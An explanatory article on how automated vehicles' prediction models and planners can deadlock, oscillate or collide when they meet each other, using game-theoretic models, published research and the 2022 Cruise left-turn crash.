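# Can automated vehicles that predict each other's behaviour destabilise traffic?

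## How automated vehicles use predictions, and what counts as instability

In an automated vehicle, such as a robotaxi, software makes the driving decisions instead of a human. The software needs more than the current positions of other traffic, because a car that is far away now may be in the way three seconds later. It therefore contains a prediction model, which estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds, and a planner, which uses those estimates to choose the vehicle's own path and speed.

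An automated vehicle surrounded by human drivers predicts what people will do. When another nearby vehicle is also automated, the first vehicle has to predict the behaviour of a machine whose next move depends partly on what it predicts the first vehicle will do. Human drivers face much the same problem at every junction and usually manage it. Whether software does as well depends on what it predicts and what it leaves out.

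### One planning cycle at a left turn

In a country that drives on the right, a car making an unprotected left turn has to cross the path of oncoming traffic with no green arrow to hold that traffic back. If another car is coming, *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) calls the situation a space-sharing conflict, meaning that an observer could reasonably infer that both cars intend to occupy the same patch of road at the same time in the near future.

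The cycle starts with perception, in which software uses sensor data to locate the car on its map and list the objects around it, with their positions, speeds and headings. If the oncoming car is 70 metres from the point where the two paths cross and travels at a steady 50 km/h, it will get there in about five seconds.

The prediction model turns this list into possible futures, often a handful for each road user, each with a probability. It might give the oncoming car an 80% chance of driving straight on and a 20% chance of slowing down for a right turn. The planner then compares candidate trajectories (paths with timing): turn now, creep forward, or wait. It typically scores each one for progress, comfort, and collisions or near misses with the predicted traffic. A four-second turn started now would leave a one-second margin if the oncoming car drives straight on.

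*The Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning Automated Driving Systems* (Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways planners treat unlikely futures. A worst-case planner judges each candidate plan by its worst predicted outcome and ignores the probabilities, which tends to make it wait. A contingency planner requires the first stretch of the plan to be safe in all predicted futures and weighs later outcomes by their probability. It may creep forward, because that is a sensible start whether it later proceeds or gives up.

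A controller converts the chosen trajectory into steering and acceleration. The car follows only the beginning of that trajectory before new observations arrive and the cycle repeats, usually several times a second. This replanning corrects many bad forecasts. If the oncoming car does not slow down as predicted, for example, the first car will detect this in the next cycle. But an automated oncoming car is also replanning, and its prediction model now takes the first car's creeping as one of its inputs.

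### What each kind of forecast assumes

Most existing systems still predict first and plan second, according to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025). The forecast for the oncoming car is then the same whether the turning car goes or waits. Hagedorn and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lane change. The prediction model gives three possible futures for a car in the target lane, and the only plan that avoids all three is to stay in the current lane. So the vehicle never merges, although the other driver might well have made room. If no movement looks safe, the vehicle stands still, which roboticists call the frozen-robot problem. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, point out that more accurate forecasting does not fix this, because the forecasts still leave out how the vehicle's own plan affects other people's behaviour.

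A conditional prediction model takes a candidate plan as an input and forecasts how other road users will react if the vehicle follows it. For example, it might predict that an oncoming car will brake if the vehicle starts turning now. This lets the vehicle use gaps that open only if others react to its move, but its safety then depends on them reacting as predicted. Hagedorn and colleagues warn that a planner which assumes the reaction most favourable to its plan, without allowing for a different one, becomes overconfident and can drive aggressively.

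In joint planning, a vehicle computes trajectories for itself and all the other vehicles in one step, chooses the combination that is best overall, and carries out its own part. According to the same review, the problem is that the other drivers don't know their parts. The method treats all participants as if they shared one objective, so if the calculation includes the turning car's destination, it in effect assumes that everyone will help that car get there. This assumption becomes reasonable where vehicles can communicate and negotiate, or where a central server assigns the plans.

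Some newer planners model how the vehicle and the other driver influence each other, while treating the other driver's reaction as uncertain. The vehicle can then try to provoke one reaction while staying ready for several. This requires more computation. One approach builds a tree of possible actions and reactions, in which the number of branches grows exponentially with depth. Hagedorn and colleagues describe two such planners that stop at two stages.

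All these designs are usually discussed in terms of one automated vehicle among ordinary drivers. When two vehicles with the same design meet, its weaknesses can cause different problems, even without a broken sensor or a programming error. Two worst-case planners can both wait because each forecasts that the other car might go. Two planners that each rely on the other car braking can both go. Two joint planners will choose compatible actions if they compute the same combination, but there is no particular reason to expect this of software from two different companies.

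### M2I and one-way influence

Predicting reactions is hard partly because the possible combinations of behaviour multiply with each added road user. A model that forecasts each road user separately (a marginal forecast) may predict a sensible path for each of two cars, even though the cars would collide if both followed those paths. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) argues that planners are better served by joint forecasts, which cover the whole scene consistently. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) reports that many benchmarks still mainly score marginal forecasts, and that a forecast that scores well on them may not be useful to a planner.

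*Anticipating others' behavior on the road* (Zewe, 2022) describes M2I, a prediction system that researchers at MIT and Tsinghua University published in 2022. M2I simplifies prediction by breaking a scene into pairs of road users. A first model guesses which of the two will pass (the influencer) and which will yield (the reactor). A second model forecasts the influencer's movement, assuming it behaves independently, and a third forecasts the reactor's movement given what the influencer does. The system then keeps the six most likely joint futures for the next eight seconds.

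At a left turn the labels usually look natural, with the oncoming car as the influencer and the turning car as the reactor. *FJMP* (2022), a successor to M2I that extends the labels to many vehicles, reports this assignment in its left-turn examples. However, M2I's training labels were assigned in hindsight. When the paths of two recorded road users came close, the one that reached the shared spot first counted as passing. A recording in which both drivers hesitated and then settled who would go first therefore gets the same kind of label as one in which neither driver was in doubt.

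The scheme cannot represent two vehicles influencing each other. Zewe gives the example of two vehicles at a four-way stop that both nudge forward because their drivers are unsure who should yield. Neither is independent of the other, so neither fits the role of influencer. The many-vehicle version in *FJMP* has the same limit because it arranges influences in a graph without loops. If car A affects car B and car B affects car C, the graph cannot show B or C affecting A.

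Current predictors have loosened this without removing it. *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) splits each road user's behaviour into a plan based on what others are expected to do and a later local adjustment, so nobody has to be purely an influencer. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) conditions on only a rough version of another vehicle's future, such as "turning left", which an observer can infer from an indicator light. Distelzweig and colleagues' *INTERACT* system also relies on broad intent. For each of a small set of possible manoeuvres, it simulates the scene step by step, replacing its own vehicle's simulated move with the planned one so that the simulated neighbours respond to it. It then adjusts each manoeuvre slightly, because Distelzweig and colleagues assume that small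 changes will not alter the reaction.

These designs are more sophisticated than most. Distelzweig and colleagues also report that most prediction models still do not take the vehicle's own plan into account. They add that, on nuPlan, a widely used simulation benchmark built from recorded driving, the strongest planners that reason about other traffic assume it will keep its present velocity. Commercial fleets may use quite different methods. A conditional model learns reactions from recorded traffic in which nearly all the drivers were presumably human, so its forecast of how an automated car will react is an extrapolation.

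### Best response, Nash equilibrium and convention

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In game theory, an agent's best response is the action that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. The turning car's best response is to wait if it expects the oncoming car to keep going, and to turn if it expects the oncoming car to stop.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. In the left turn, two obvious equilibria are for the oncoming car to go first while the turning car waits, or the reverse. Both cars waiting is not an equilibrium, because either car would gain by moving while the other stayed still. So if two cars stay stuck, the cause is probably mistaken or unsettled expectations.

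A convention is a shared rule for choosing one of several workable joint plans. Driving on the right is a convention, and so is the rule that a turning car gives way to oncoming traffic. Conventions make prediction much easier, but they don't cover every situation, such as when two cars meet in a narrow passage or arrive at the same time, or when one driver waves the other through.

*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that looks for an equilibrium by repeated best responses. The vehicle starts from ordinary separate forecasts, then lets each simulated road user in turn shift its preferences towards the trajectories that suit it best given everyone else's, including the vehicle's own. It runs a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the preferences have settled. It also checks the result against how the real neighbours move, and relies more on the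 original forecasts where the match is poor. That check matters because one vehicle simulates everyone's responses, and a second vehicle may be running its own version and reaching a different equilibrium.

### Four kinds of instability, and an ordinary error for contrast

In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi turning left in San Francisco stopped in the intersection and was hit by an oncoming car. McFarland reports in *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash* that the software had predicted the car would turn in front of the robotaxi, but the car drove straight on. Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, adds that the car was well above the speed limit in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. A safety feature called the reflexive planner had braked the robotaxi hard in mid-turn to avoid what it calculated would be a severe front-end collision.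 In the filing, titled *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns.

That crash involved a prediction error about a single road user. The other driver was apparently going straight whatever the robotaxi did, and a better forecast of that car would have prevented the crash. In the cases below, there may be no settled intention to forecast, because each vehicle's next move depends on what the other is about to do. The distinction between these two kinds of case is not perfectly sharp, since the oncoming driver could perhaps have reacted to the stopped car, but it is good enough to sort most incidents.

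Two automated cars can collide because their plans are incompatible. Suppose one is turning left across the other's path. The turning car's software predicts that the oncoming car will brake if the turning car starts firmly, so it starts. The oncoming car's software predicts that the turning car will stop if the oncoming car holds its speed, so it holds its speed. This failure is called equilibrium mismatch, because each plan would have worked if the other car had followed the matching one. Changing either plan would have prevented the crash, so it makes little sense to blame one forecast. Replanning will often resolve the conflict within a few cycles, and the cars collide only if time runs out first.

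In a **deadlock**, each vehicle in a group waits for another in the group to move. *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) reports deadlocks in simulation among vehicles that first predicted how others would move and then planned their own motion. Over 30 runs of each scene, with small changes to the starting positions and speeds, vehicles deadlocked in 30% of runs at a T-junction and 73.3% at a lane merge. According to the paper, the model at first predicts that one vehicle will yield and the other will advance. Then both hesitate slightly, the predictions begin to include that hesitation, and neither vehicle has a reason to go first. The percentages come from one planner in two cramped scenes, so they don't measure how often deadlocks occur on real roads, but the simulations do show a standstill that the predictions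 helped to sustain. Robotaxis that all stop because they have lost the same data connection are a correlated failure rather than a deadlock, since none of them is waiting for another.

**Oscillation.** Two cars at a four-way stop both start, see each other start, brake, and then both conclude that the way is clear. Each car's forecast is reasonable when the software makes it but out of date once the other car acts on its own forecast. Chiva Gil and colleagues measured something close to this with four simulated robots that had to swap places across a square, which goes smoothly only if they all pass on the same side. With ordinary planning, the average change from one plan to the next was about four times as large as when the planner also penalised moves that were unlikely under a shared prediction model. This measures how much the plans changed, not how much the robots visibly swerved, although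 their average acceleration also fell steeply with the penalty.

A line of cars is unstable when a disturbance grows as it passes from car to car. For example, the first car in a line of ten slows slightly, the second brakes a little harder to restore its gap, the third brakes harder still, and the tenth comes to a stop. This can happen even if every car forecasts the one in front almost perfectly, because each response is larger than the change it responds to. A line in which disturbances shrink from car to car has string stability. The same thing can happen across a road network when navigation software correctly forecasts that a side street would be empty, but then makes the forecast wrong by sending so many vehicles there that the street jams.

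## Game theory of two vehicles at one crossing point

Most of these failures can arise with just two cars and one patch of road. *Game Theory Models for the Verification of the Collective Behaviour of Autonomous Cars* (Varga, 2017) describes two automated cars that meet on a street where parked cars leave room for only one to pass. If both go, they block each other, and if both wait, neither gets through. Two cars at an unmarked junction face the same choice, but they may collide if both go.

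### The crossing as a game of chicken

Game theorists call this kind of encounter chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose each car must either go or yield, with no advance information about what the other will do. The penalties below are invented for easy arithmetic, and one unit might stand for a few seconds of delay.

| | Car B goes | Car B yields |
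|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | A pays 100, B pays 100 | A pays 0, B pays 1 |
| **Car A yields** | A pays 1, B pays 0 | A pays 2, B pays 2 |

If B yields, A loses 0 by going and 2 by yielding, so its best response is to go. If B goes, A loses 100 by going and 1 by yielding, so its best response is to yield. The same holds for B. There are therefore two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither car chooses at random: A goes and B yields, or B goes and A yields.

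There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each car goes with probability p. Randomising is optimal for a car only if going and yielding have the same expected loss. The expected loss from going is 100p, because the other car also goes with probability p. The expected loss from yielding is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. These are equal when 100p = 2 − p, so p = 2/101, or just under 2%.

Both cars then yield in (99/101)² of encounters, about 96%. Both go in (2/101)², about one encounter in 2,550. In the remaining 3.9%, one goes and the other yields. The average cost is 1.98 per car, almost twice the yielding car's cost in either pure equilibrium. A fixed rule would therefore make both cars better off, even the one that always yields.

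A crash is far more than 100 times as bad as a short wait. With a crash cost of 10,000, each car goes with probability 2/10,001, so both go about once in 25 million encounters and both yield 99.96% of the time. Impatience makes each car more likely to go. If the crash cost stays at 100 but the cost of both waiting rises from 2 to 10, each car goes about 9% of the time and both go once in about 119 encounters.

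These figures assume that the encounter ends if both cars wait, but in practice the cars would have to try again. If they kept choosing with the original probabilities, it would take about 25 rounds on average before at least one moved, and in 1% of encounters both would move in that round. Agents that foresaw the repeated stalls would consider waiting worse and go more often, so for them 1% is probably too low. However, "both go" in this game means that both cars commit past the point where braking helps, whereas two real cars that both start to move can usually still brake.

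Varga objects that cars must not choose at random in a situation like this, but a planner that never does so can produce much the same outcome. The worst-case planner described earlier compares the worst result of going (100) with the worst result of yielding (2) and always yields, so two such planners never crash but never get through the crossing either. Without a convention, cautious agents mostly stall and rarely crash, whether they choose at random or follow a fixed rule.

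### When each car picks a different equilibrium

A planner can also compute one of the pure equilibria and carry out its own part. This is much more efficient if the other car's planner picks the same one. If each planner picks the equilibrium in which its own car goes first, both cars go. If each picks the one in which the other car goes first, both wait, so the equilibrium mismatch described earlier can end in a stall as well as a crash.

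If each car chose between the two equilibria by flipping a fair coin, both would go in a quarter of encounters. The average cost would be 25.75 per car, compared with 1.98 for the cautious agents above, because neither car could be confident that the other would follow the same equilibrium.

*Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) studies a less abstract version, in which simulated agents choose their steering and acceleration continuously over ten seconds. With two agents on crossing paths, the solver found two types of equilibrium, one for each order of passing, and the agent that passed first did slightly better. With three agents, the solver found eight types. In six, the agents pass one after another, with one type for each possible order. In the other two, all three curve round one another, either clockwise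 or counterclockwise.

To solve this, they have the robot work out which equilibrium the others are using. It solves the game from many random starting guesses (50 in the three-agent case) to get a set of candidate equilibria. As the others move, it gives more weight to the candidates that predicted their movements well, then plays its own part in the most likely one. In 100 simulated encounters, all three agents did better on their own objectives than when the robot picked an equilibrium at random and stuck to it.

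However, the method makes the robot a follower. Peters and colleagues assume that the humans have already agreed on an equilibrium among themselves, through subtle cues that are hard for robots to interpret. If two automated cars both ran the method, neither would have a settled choice for the other to infer, and each might switch to the plan it had just attributed to the other. The formulation also always numbers the robot as player 1. This is harmless with one robot, but two automated cars would each be player 1 in their own calculations, and if the solver tended to favour player 1, both would go forward.

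*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer select the equilibrium instead. Its algorithm searches through joint trajectories, discards any that a robot could improve on by changing only its own path, and returns the equilibrium that scores best on a global objective. In a simulated merge across two lanes, changing the weights in that objective produced four different equilibria, which ranged from squeezing aggressively between the other cars to waiting too cautiously. Engle and colleagues argue that the global objective usually has a unique best equilibrium, so all the robots will converge on it.

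This works if the robots share the objective. If two companies each gave their own passengers slightly more weight, each could compute a correct equilibrium in which its own car goes first. Engle and colleagues acknowledge that an objective may favour some robots and so give others an incentive to defect. They suggest that in driving an external arbitrator might set the objective.

Some planners avoid the choice between equilibria by assigning roles. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action and a follower responds to it. At the crossing, the leader goes because it expects the follower to yield. Peters et al. and Engle et al. both note that such planners tend to make the leader too aggressive. A more basic difficulty with two automated cars is that both may plan as the leader.

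### Speeds that respond to speeds

The chicken game has each car choose once. A real car replans several times a second, and can slow down by degrees. A small model captures this. Let each car choose a speed between 0 (stopped) and 1 (full speed), and let its best response be

own speed = 1.25 − 1.5 × the other car's predicted speed,

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. Each car predicts that the other will keep its latest speed. This is crude, but as noted earlier, some of the strongest planners on nuPlan make nearly the same assumption.

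The model has the same three equilibria as chicken. In two of them, one car drives at full speed and the other stops, and each car's speed is the best response to the other's. In the third, both cars drive at a speed of 0.5, since 1.25 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

If both cars start at 0.6 and respond at the same moment, each sees the other at 0.6 and slows to 0.35. Each then sees the other at 0.35 and speeds up to 0.725. Both cars make the same wrong forecast at every step. Each response moves their speed to the other side of 0.5 and 1.5 times as far from it, until it reaches the limits of 0 and 1. The next speeds are therefore 0.1625, 1 and 0, and the cars continue to go and stop together for as long as the model runs.

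If the cars instead take turns adjusting their speeds, they avoid this problem. Car A slows to 0.35 while B holds its speed. B then speeds up to 0.725, A slows to 0.1625, B goes to full speed, and A stops. Varga reaches a related conclusion about route choice, attributing the remaining instability to agents deciding simultaneously.

Another way to stop the flipping is damping, in which each car moves only part of the way to its best response at each step. If it moves 30% of the way, a car at 0.6 whose best response is 0.35 slows only to 0.525. Two cars that both start at 0.6 then settle at 0.5 almost at once, because each step leaves them a quarter as far from 0.5 as before.

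Any difference between the cars, however, grows by 15% per step. The faster car slows a little less than the slower one, so the difference widens until one goes and the other yields. If they start at 0.61 and 0.59, it takes about 25 steps for one to rise above 0.8 and the other to fall below 0.2. This takes 2.5 seconds at ten steps a second and 5 seconds at five steps a second. The oncoming car in the earlier left-turn example needed about five seconds to reach the crossing point, so five steps a second would be too slow.

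In the model, two cars with exactly the same speed stay at 0.5, or half speed. If they are also equally far from the crossing point, they will arrive together, and something outside the model, such as an emergency brake, has to separate them.

In general, whether disturbances die out depends on how steeply each car responds to the other. Suppose that near the shared equilibrium, one car slows by *a* for each unit that the other speeds up, and the other car slows by *b* in return. A disturbance is multiplied by *ab* each time it passes from one car to the other and back. If both cars move all the way to their best responses, disturbances die out when *ab* is less than 1 and grow when it is more than 1. In the example, *ab* is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

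If each car moves only a fraction *k* of the way, a disturbance has two parts that behave differently:

- The joint part, in which both cars speed up or slow down together, changes by a factor of 1 − *k* − *k*√(*ab*) per step. It dies out if *k* is below 2/(1 + √(*ab*)), which is 0.8 in the example.
- The difference between the cars changes by a factor of 1 − *k* + *k*√(*ab*) per step. It grows whenever *ab* is above 1, however small *k* is.

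(If *a* and *b* are unequal, both parts have to weight the cars to match, but the factors are the same.) So damping can always stop the flipping in this model, and it never prevents the cars from separating into one that goes and one that yields.

At a crossing, it is desirable for the shared equilibrium to be unstable, because if the responses were gentle enough for *ab* to be below 1, both cars would settle at half speed and arrive together. In a line of cars on a motorway, a growing difference is undesirable. Damping also has a drawback, since a car that moves only 30% of the way towards its best response will be slow to react to a child in the road unless the software makes an exception for emergencies.

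It is hard to say where real planners fall, because they evaluate whole trajectories instead of a single speed, and a planner that switches abruptly from "go" to "wait" has, in effect, a very steep response at the switching point. The model shows that flipping can occur even with accurate sensors and optimal responses, but it can't be used to estimate how often actual cars would flip.

### Level-k reasoning

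The cars in the speed model do not predict how the other car will respond to them. Level-k reasoning adds this prediction one step at a time. *Safety-Critical Decision Making and Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Lin, 2026) describes a level-0 agent as one that acts without strategy, for example at random, and a level-k agent as one that chooses its best response on the assumption that everyone else is at level k − 1.

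In the chicken game, suppose a level-0 car always goes. A level-1 car predicts this and yields. A level-2 car predicts that the other car will yield, so it goes. This alternation continues, so odd levels yield and even levels go. A level-1 car and a level-2 car therefore cross without trouble, but two level-1 cars stall and two level-2 cars crash. The pattern from level 1 up is the same if the level-0 car decides by a fair coin toss, because the expected loss against such a car is 50 from going and 1.5 from yielding.

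Two cars at the same level clash because each wrongly assumes that it reasons one step further than the other. Deeper reasoning doesn't help, since two level-10 cars crash just as two level-2 cars do. Roboticists had the same problem when they tried recursive prediction for collision avoidance. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha report in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* that the chosen velocities alternate between odd and even levels of recursion and may never converge.

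The same thing happens in the speed model. If both cars start at 0.6 and each predicts that the other will respond to its current speed, each expects the other to slow to 0.35 and so speeds up to 0.725. Each then expects the other to slow to 0.1625, so it goes to full speed. Both stay there, each still predicting that the other is about to stop. If they start at 0.4, both end up stopped. The extra step of reasoning replaces the flipping with a crash or a deadlock. A planner that checked its forecasts against what the other car did would detect the error, possibly in time to act on it.

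Cars that run the same software will normally reason at the same level, which makes a single-company fleet an awkward case for this approach. But usually one car is closer, is moving faster or has a green light, and then both may agree on who should go, whatever level they use. Symmetric cases are harder. In Lin's example, eight vehicles approach an intersection from equal distances, so none has a natural advantage and all may wait.

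Lin redesigns the hierarchy so that level 0 produces a cautious baseline trajectory instead of a random action, and the higher levels are supposed to inherit its safety margins. Caution at level 0 wouldn't be enough in a simple game of chicken, because if level 0 always yielded, level 1 would always go, and two level-1 cars would crash. But Lin's planner also removes actions it classifies as unsafe before comparing the rest, and it assigns reasoning levels according to how soon vehicles would collide, so two cars need not have the same level. This assignment rule works as a convention and depends on the cars assigning compatible levels.

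### Reciprocal velocity obstacles

Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes both step to one side, then both to the other, and so on. Roboticists call this a reciprocal dance. Robots can also sway back and forth after settling on a side to pass, and in 2008 van den Berg, Lin and Manocha set out mainly to eliminate this swaying.

The starting point was an existing method called the velocity obstacle. For robot A, the velocity obstacle of robot B is the set of velocities that would eventually make A hit B if B kept its present velocity. In each planning cycle, A picks a velocity outside this set, preferably one that points towards its goal.

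Suppose, for illustration, that two robots approach almost head-on and need a combined sideways speed of 1 metre per second to pass safely. Robot A assumes that B won't move aside, so it swerves at the full 1 m/s, and B does the same. They now have twice the sideways speed they need. In the next cycle, each robot sees that the other's swerve alone is enough and returns to its straight path. This puts them back on a collision course, so both swerve again. Van den Berg and colleagues prove that after such a double swerve the old velocities always look safe again, so if both robots prefer them, both will return to them.

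The reciprocal velocity obstacle method drops the assumption that the other robot does nothing. Each robot chooses the average of its current velocity and a velocity outside the other's velocity obstacle. In the example, each robot changes its velocity by 0.5 m/s. Neither can return to its straight path, because the other's 0.5 m/s would not be enough on its own to avoid a collision. This damps each robot's correction by half, so that the two corrections add up to exactly the avoidance the pair needs.

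Van den Berg and colleagues prove that the new velocities are collision-free if both robots pass on the same side, and that the robots will choose the same side if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one. Under those conditions, the method also prevents the corridor dance between two robots. Robots that meet exactly head-on still need a tie-breaker, because the permitted velocities to the left and right are equally close to the current one.

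The proofs require both robots to follow the rule. The robots can split the avoiding unequally, such as 30% and 70%, but their shares must add up to 100%. If two manufacturers each programmed their vehicles to do 30%, the pair would make only 60% of the needed correction in the first cycle and have to make the rest later. Snape, van den Berg and colleagues later developed a successor in *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle* and applied it to small wheeled robots, again without central coordination or communication.

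Cars are a harder case than these robots. The original method treats agents as shapes that can move in any direction on an open plane, within limits on speed and acceleration. A car at a junction can rarely move aside. It has to pass either before or after the other car, so the two cars can't avoid a collision by each making half of the adjustment.

### The freezing robot

In 2010, Trautman and Krause published the best-known analysis of the frozen-robot problem described earlier, for robots in crowds. A robot that forecasts each pedestrian separately becomes less certain about where they will be the further ahead it predicts. In a dense crowd, every path soon crosses somewhere a pedestrian might be, so the robot stops or takes an absurd detour.

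They argued, as Distelzweig and colleagues did later, that better forecasts aren't enough. If people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, even a perfect forecast of their present courses shows no gap. Pedestrians get through such crowds because others make room for them, so the robot needs a model in which people and robot avoid each other.

This argument seems right to methodological critics of separate forecasting when an automated car is driving among humans, and it explains why conditional and joint planners exist. It is less reassuring when two automated cars meet at a crossing. In a crowd, everyone can give up a little space, so it does little harm if two agents both count on cooperation. When only one car can pass, expecting cooperation doesn't determine which car will yield.

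### Can rational agents learn to predict each other?

Two planners that meet often enough might learn what to expect from each other. Economists have studied this kind of learning for decades, because the usual justification for Nash equilibrium is that players will learn to reach one. Some of their results are discouraging, though less so for traffic than the papers' titles suggest.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, illustrate their impossibility result with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. If A is sure that B will play tails, A plays tails. But if B predicts well, B foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. So the two players' confident forecasts cannot both be right, and if both are to predict well, at least one player must randomise.

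A perfectly rational player, however, randomises only if its options are exactly equal in value. Foster and Young suppose that each player has private payoffs, drawn once from a continuous range before play begins. A player whose observations lead it to forecast heads with probability 0.127 will randomise only if its payoffs make its options exactly equal at that forecast. Only finitely many histories are possible at any point, so there are only finitely many forecasts at which the payoffs could balance, and the chance that they do is zero. This completes the argument for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young's main contribution is a much longer proof that extends it to players who plan ahead.

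*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* proves a theorem about two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. The theorem assumes that the payoffs have small random variations the opponent can't see, and that the players learn only from each other's observed actions. Under these conditions, whatever learning rules the players use, with probability one at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts doesn't shrink to zero. The manuscript claims that forecasts are bad in almost every period, but the published abstract claims only that they are bad a positive fraction of the time.

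The crossing game is different because it has two pure equilibria. Once the cars have settled into one, each can predict the other correctly and neither gains by surprising the other. Both also want to avoid a crash. Foster and Young's corollary covers any finite game, but it relies on random payoff variations large enough to turn the game into something like matching pennies. At a crossing, that would require a driver who wanted to collide, or something equally strange. The theorem fits better when one driver tries to block a gap and another tries to slip through it, because the blocker wants to match the other driver's choice and the other driver wants to avoid a match.

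*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) studies a situation closer to the crossing. Two players who repeat a game forever begin with beliefs about each other's strategies, update those beliefs by the rules of probability, and always choose a best response to them. The theorem applies to any game, including the crossing game, in which neither player has an action that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other does, provided the players are impatient enough. The players needn't be impatient in some games, such as Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues.

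Suppose two commuters meet at the same narrow bridge every day, and the first plans to go on odd days and yield on even days. If the second adopts the same plan, they block each other on odd days and both wait on even days. The first can therefore regard his plan as best only if he is practically certain that the second won't use it too. But the plan is no more complicated or peculiar when the second uses it, so a cautious person should have taken that possibility seriously. Because the first is so sure that the second won't use the plan, he can't learn to predict the second's behaviour if the second does use it.

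"Cautious" here means what Nachbar calls neutral. Roughly, the strategies each player takes seriously must not depend on the payoffs, must be chosen by the same criteria for both players, and must include trivial variations of one another. Under this condition the players can't always both predict well and optimise. In the manuscript version, Nachbar (1996) adds that caution and rationality aren't enough to rule out failure, but that this doesn't make failure certain or even likely. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalised the result.

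Kalai and Lehrer (1993) showed that players do learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. The dispute is largely over how often this condition holds. Norman's *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) argues that Nachbar's requirement is too strong, because players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy they take seriously. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. The crossing is essentially a coordination problem about who goes first, so Norman's result is at least encouraging for it.

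Traffic rules also remove much of the difficulty. A rule that the turning car gives way violates the neutrality assumption, because it treats the two cars differently, and it lets both cars predict which equilibrium to expect. Indicators and direct communication violate another assumption, that agents learn only from each other's actions. Cars also don't need perfect forecasts, since an error of half a second does no harm if they leave a gap of two seconds.

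Repeated encounters help if they give the two sides different roles. Two particular cars may never meet again, and theorems about long-run behaviour don't apply to a single encounter. But two companies' planners may meet thousands of times, and those meetings count as repetition if the companies use them to update their software. Suppose each planner records the share of encounters in which the other has gone, and goes itself whenever that share is below 2/101, which is the best response in the original chicken game. If both start with the same record, they always act alike, yielding together about 50 times and then going together once. Each goes about 2% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but both go in about one encounter in 50 instead of one in 2,550. If their records differ enough that one goes while the other yields, that encounter pushes the records further apart, and they keep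 those roles from then on.

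## Simulated encounters between planners that predict each other

The models in the previous section show that two planners can stall, flip or crash, but not how often vehicles with realistic steering, braking and forecasts would do so. Several research groups have studied this by simulating such planners at junctions, merges and roundabouts. Their results range from no failures to a collision in almost every scenario. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the vehicles shared a basis for deciding who goes first.

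### How hesitation turned into deadlock

Deadlocks were still common when Chiva Gil and colleagues gave every vehicle the same planner and the same learned predictor in the T-junction and lane-merge tests described earlier. The predictor uses the road layout and the surrounding traffic to produce a bell-shaped probability distribution over each vehicle's position at each future moment. The distribution is wider where the forecast is less certain.

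In each cycle, the planner samples many variants of its previous plan by randomly changing the steering and acceleration. It simulates and scores each variant, then averages them into a new plan, giving more weight to those with better scores.

The deadlocks began with a slight hesitation that fed back into the forecasts. Once two slow cars are close to the same patch of road, the forecasts can show each as a possible obstacle for several seconds. Both planners then rate waiting as safer, and because both cars wait, the next forecasts show the same thing. According to Chiva Gil and colleagues, the predictor may be unable to favour either car once the situation is this ambiguous.

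Averaging the low-compute variants may also contribute, although the paper doesn't discuss this. If half of them go and half wait, the averaged plan is to creep forward, which makes the car hard to predict.

### A penalty for being unpredictable

Chiva Gil and colleagues' remedy relies on the fact that a vehicle can run the prediction model on itself. If the others use the same model, the result is roughly what they expect this vehicle to do. The planner then adds a penalty for departing from that expectation:

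total cost = sum over future steps *k* of [ordinary cost + γ^*k* × λ × KL(plan, forecast)]

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of the logarithm of (probability under the plan ÷ probability under the forecast) over positions drawn from the plan. It is zero if the plan and the forecast are identical. If both are bell curves along a line with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance *d* apart, it equals *d*²/(2σ²).

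If the forecast has a spread of 1 metre, a plan that puts the car 1 metre from its forecast position has a divergence of 0.5, and one that puts it 4 metres away has a divergence of 8. If the forecast is less certain, with a spread of 2 metres, the 4-metre departure has a divergence of only 2. The penalty is therefore small for small departures, and weaker where the forecast is less certain.

The weight λ sets how much predictability matters compared with the vehicle's own goals. The factor γ, which is below 1, reduces the penalty for later steps because the forecast will have changed by then. One of the experiments used a γ of 0.6, so a departure from the forecast five steps ahead receives about 8% of the full penalty.

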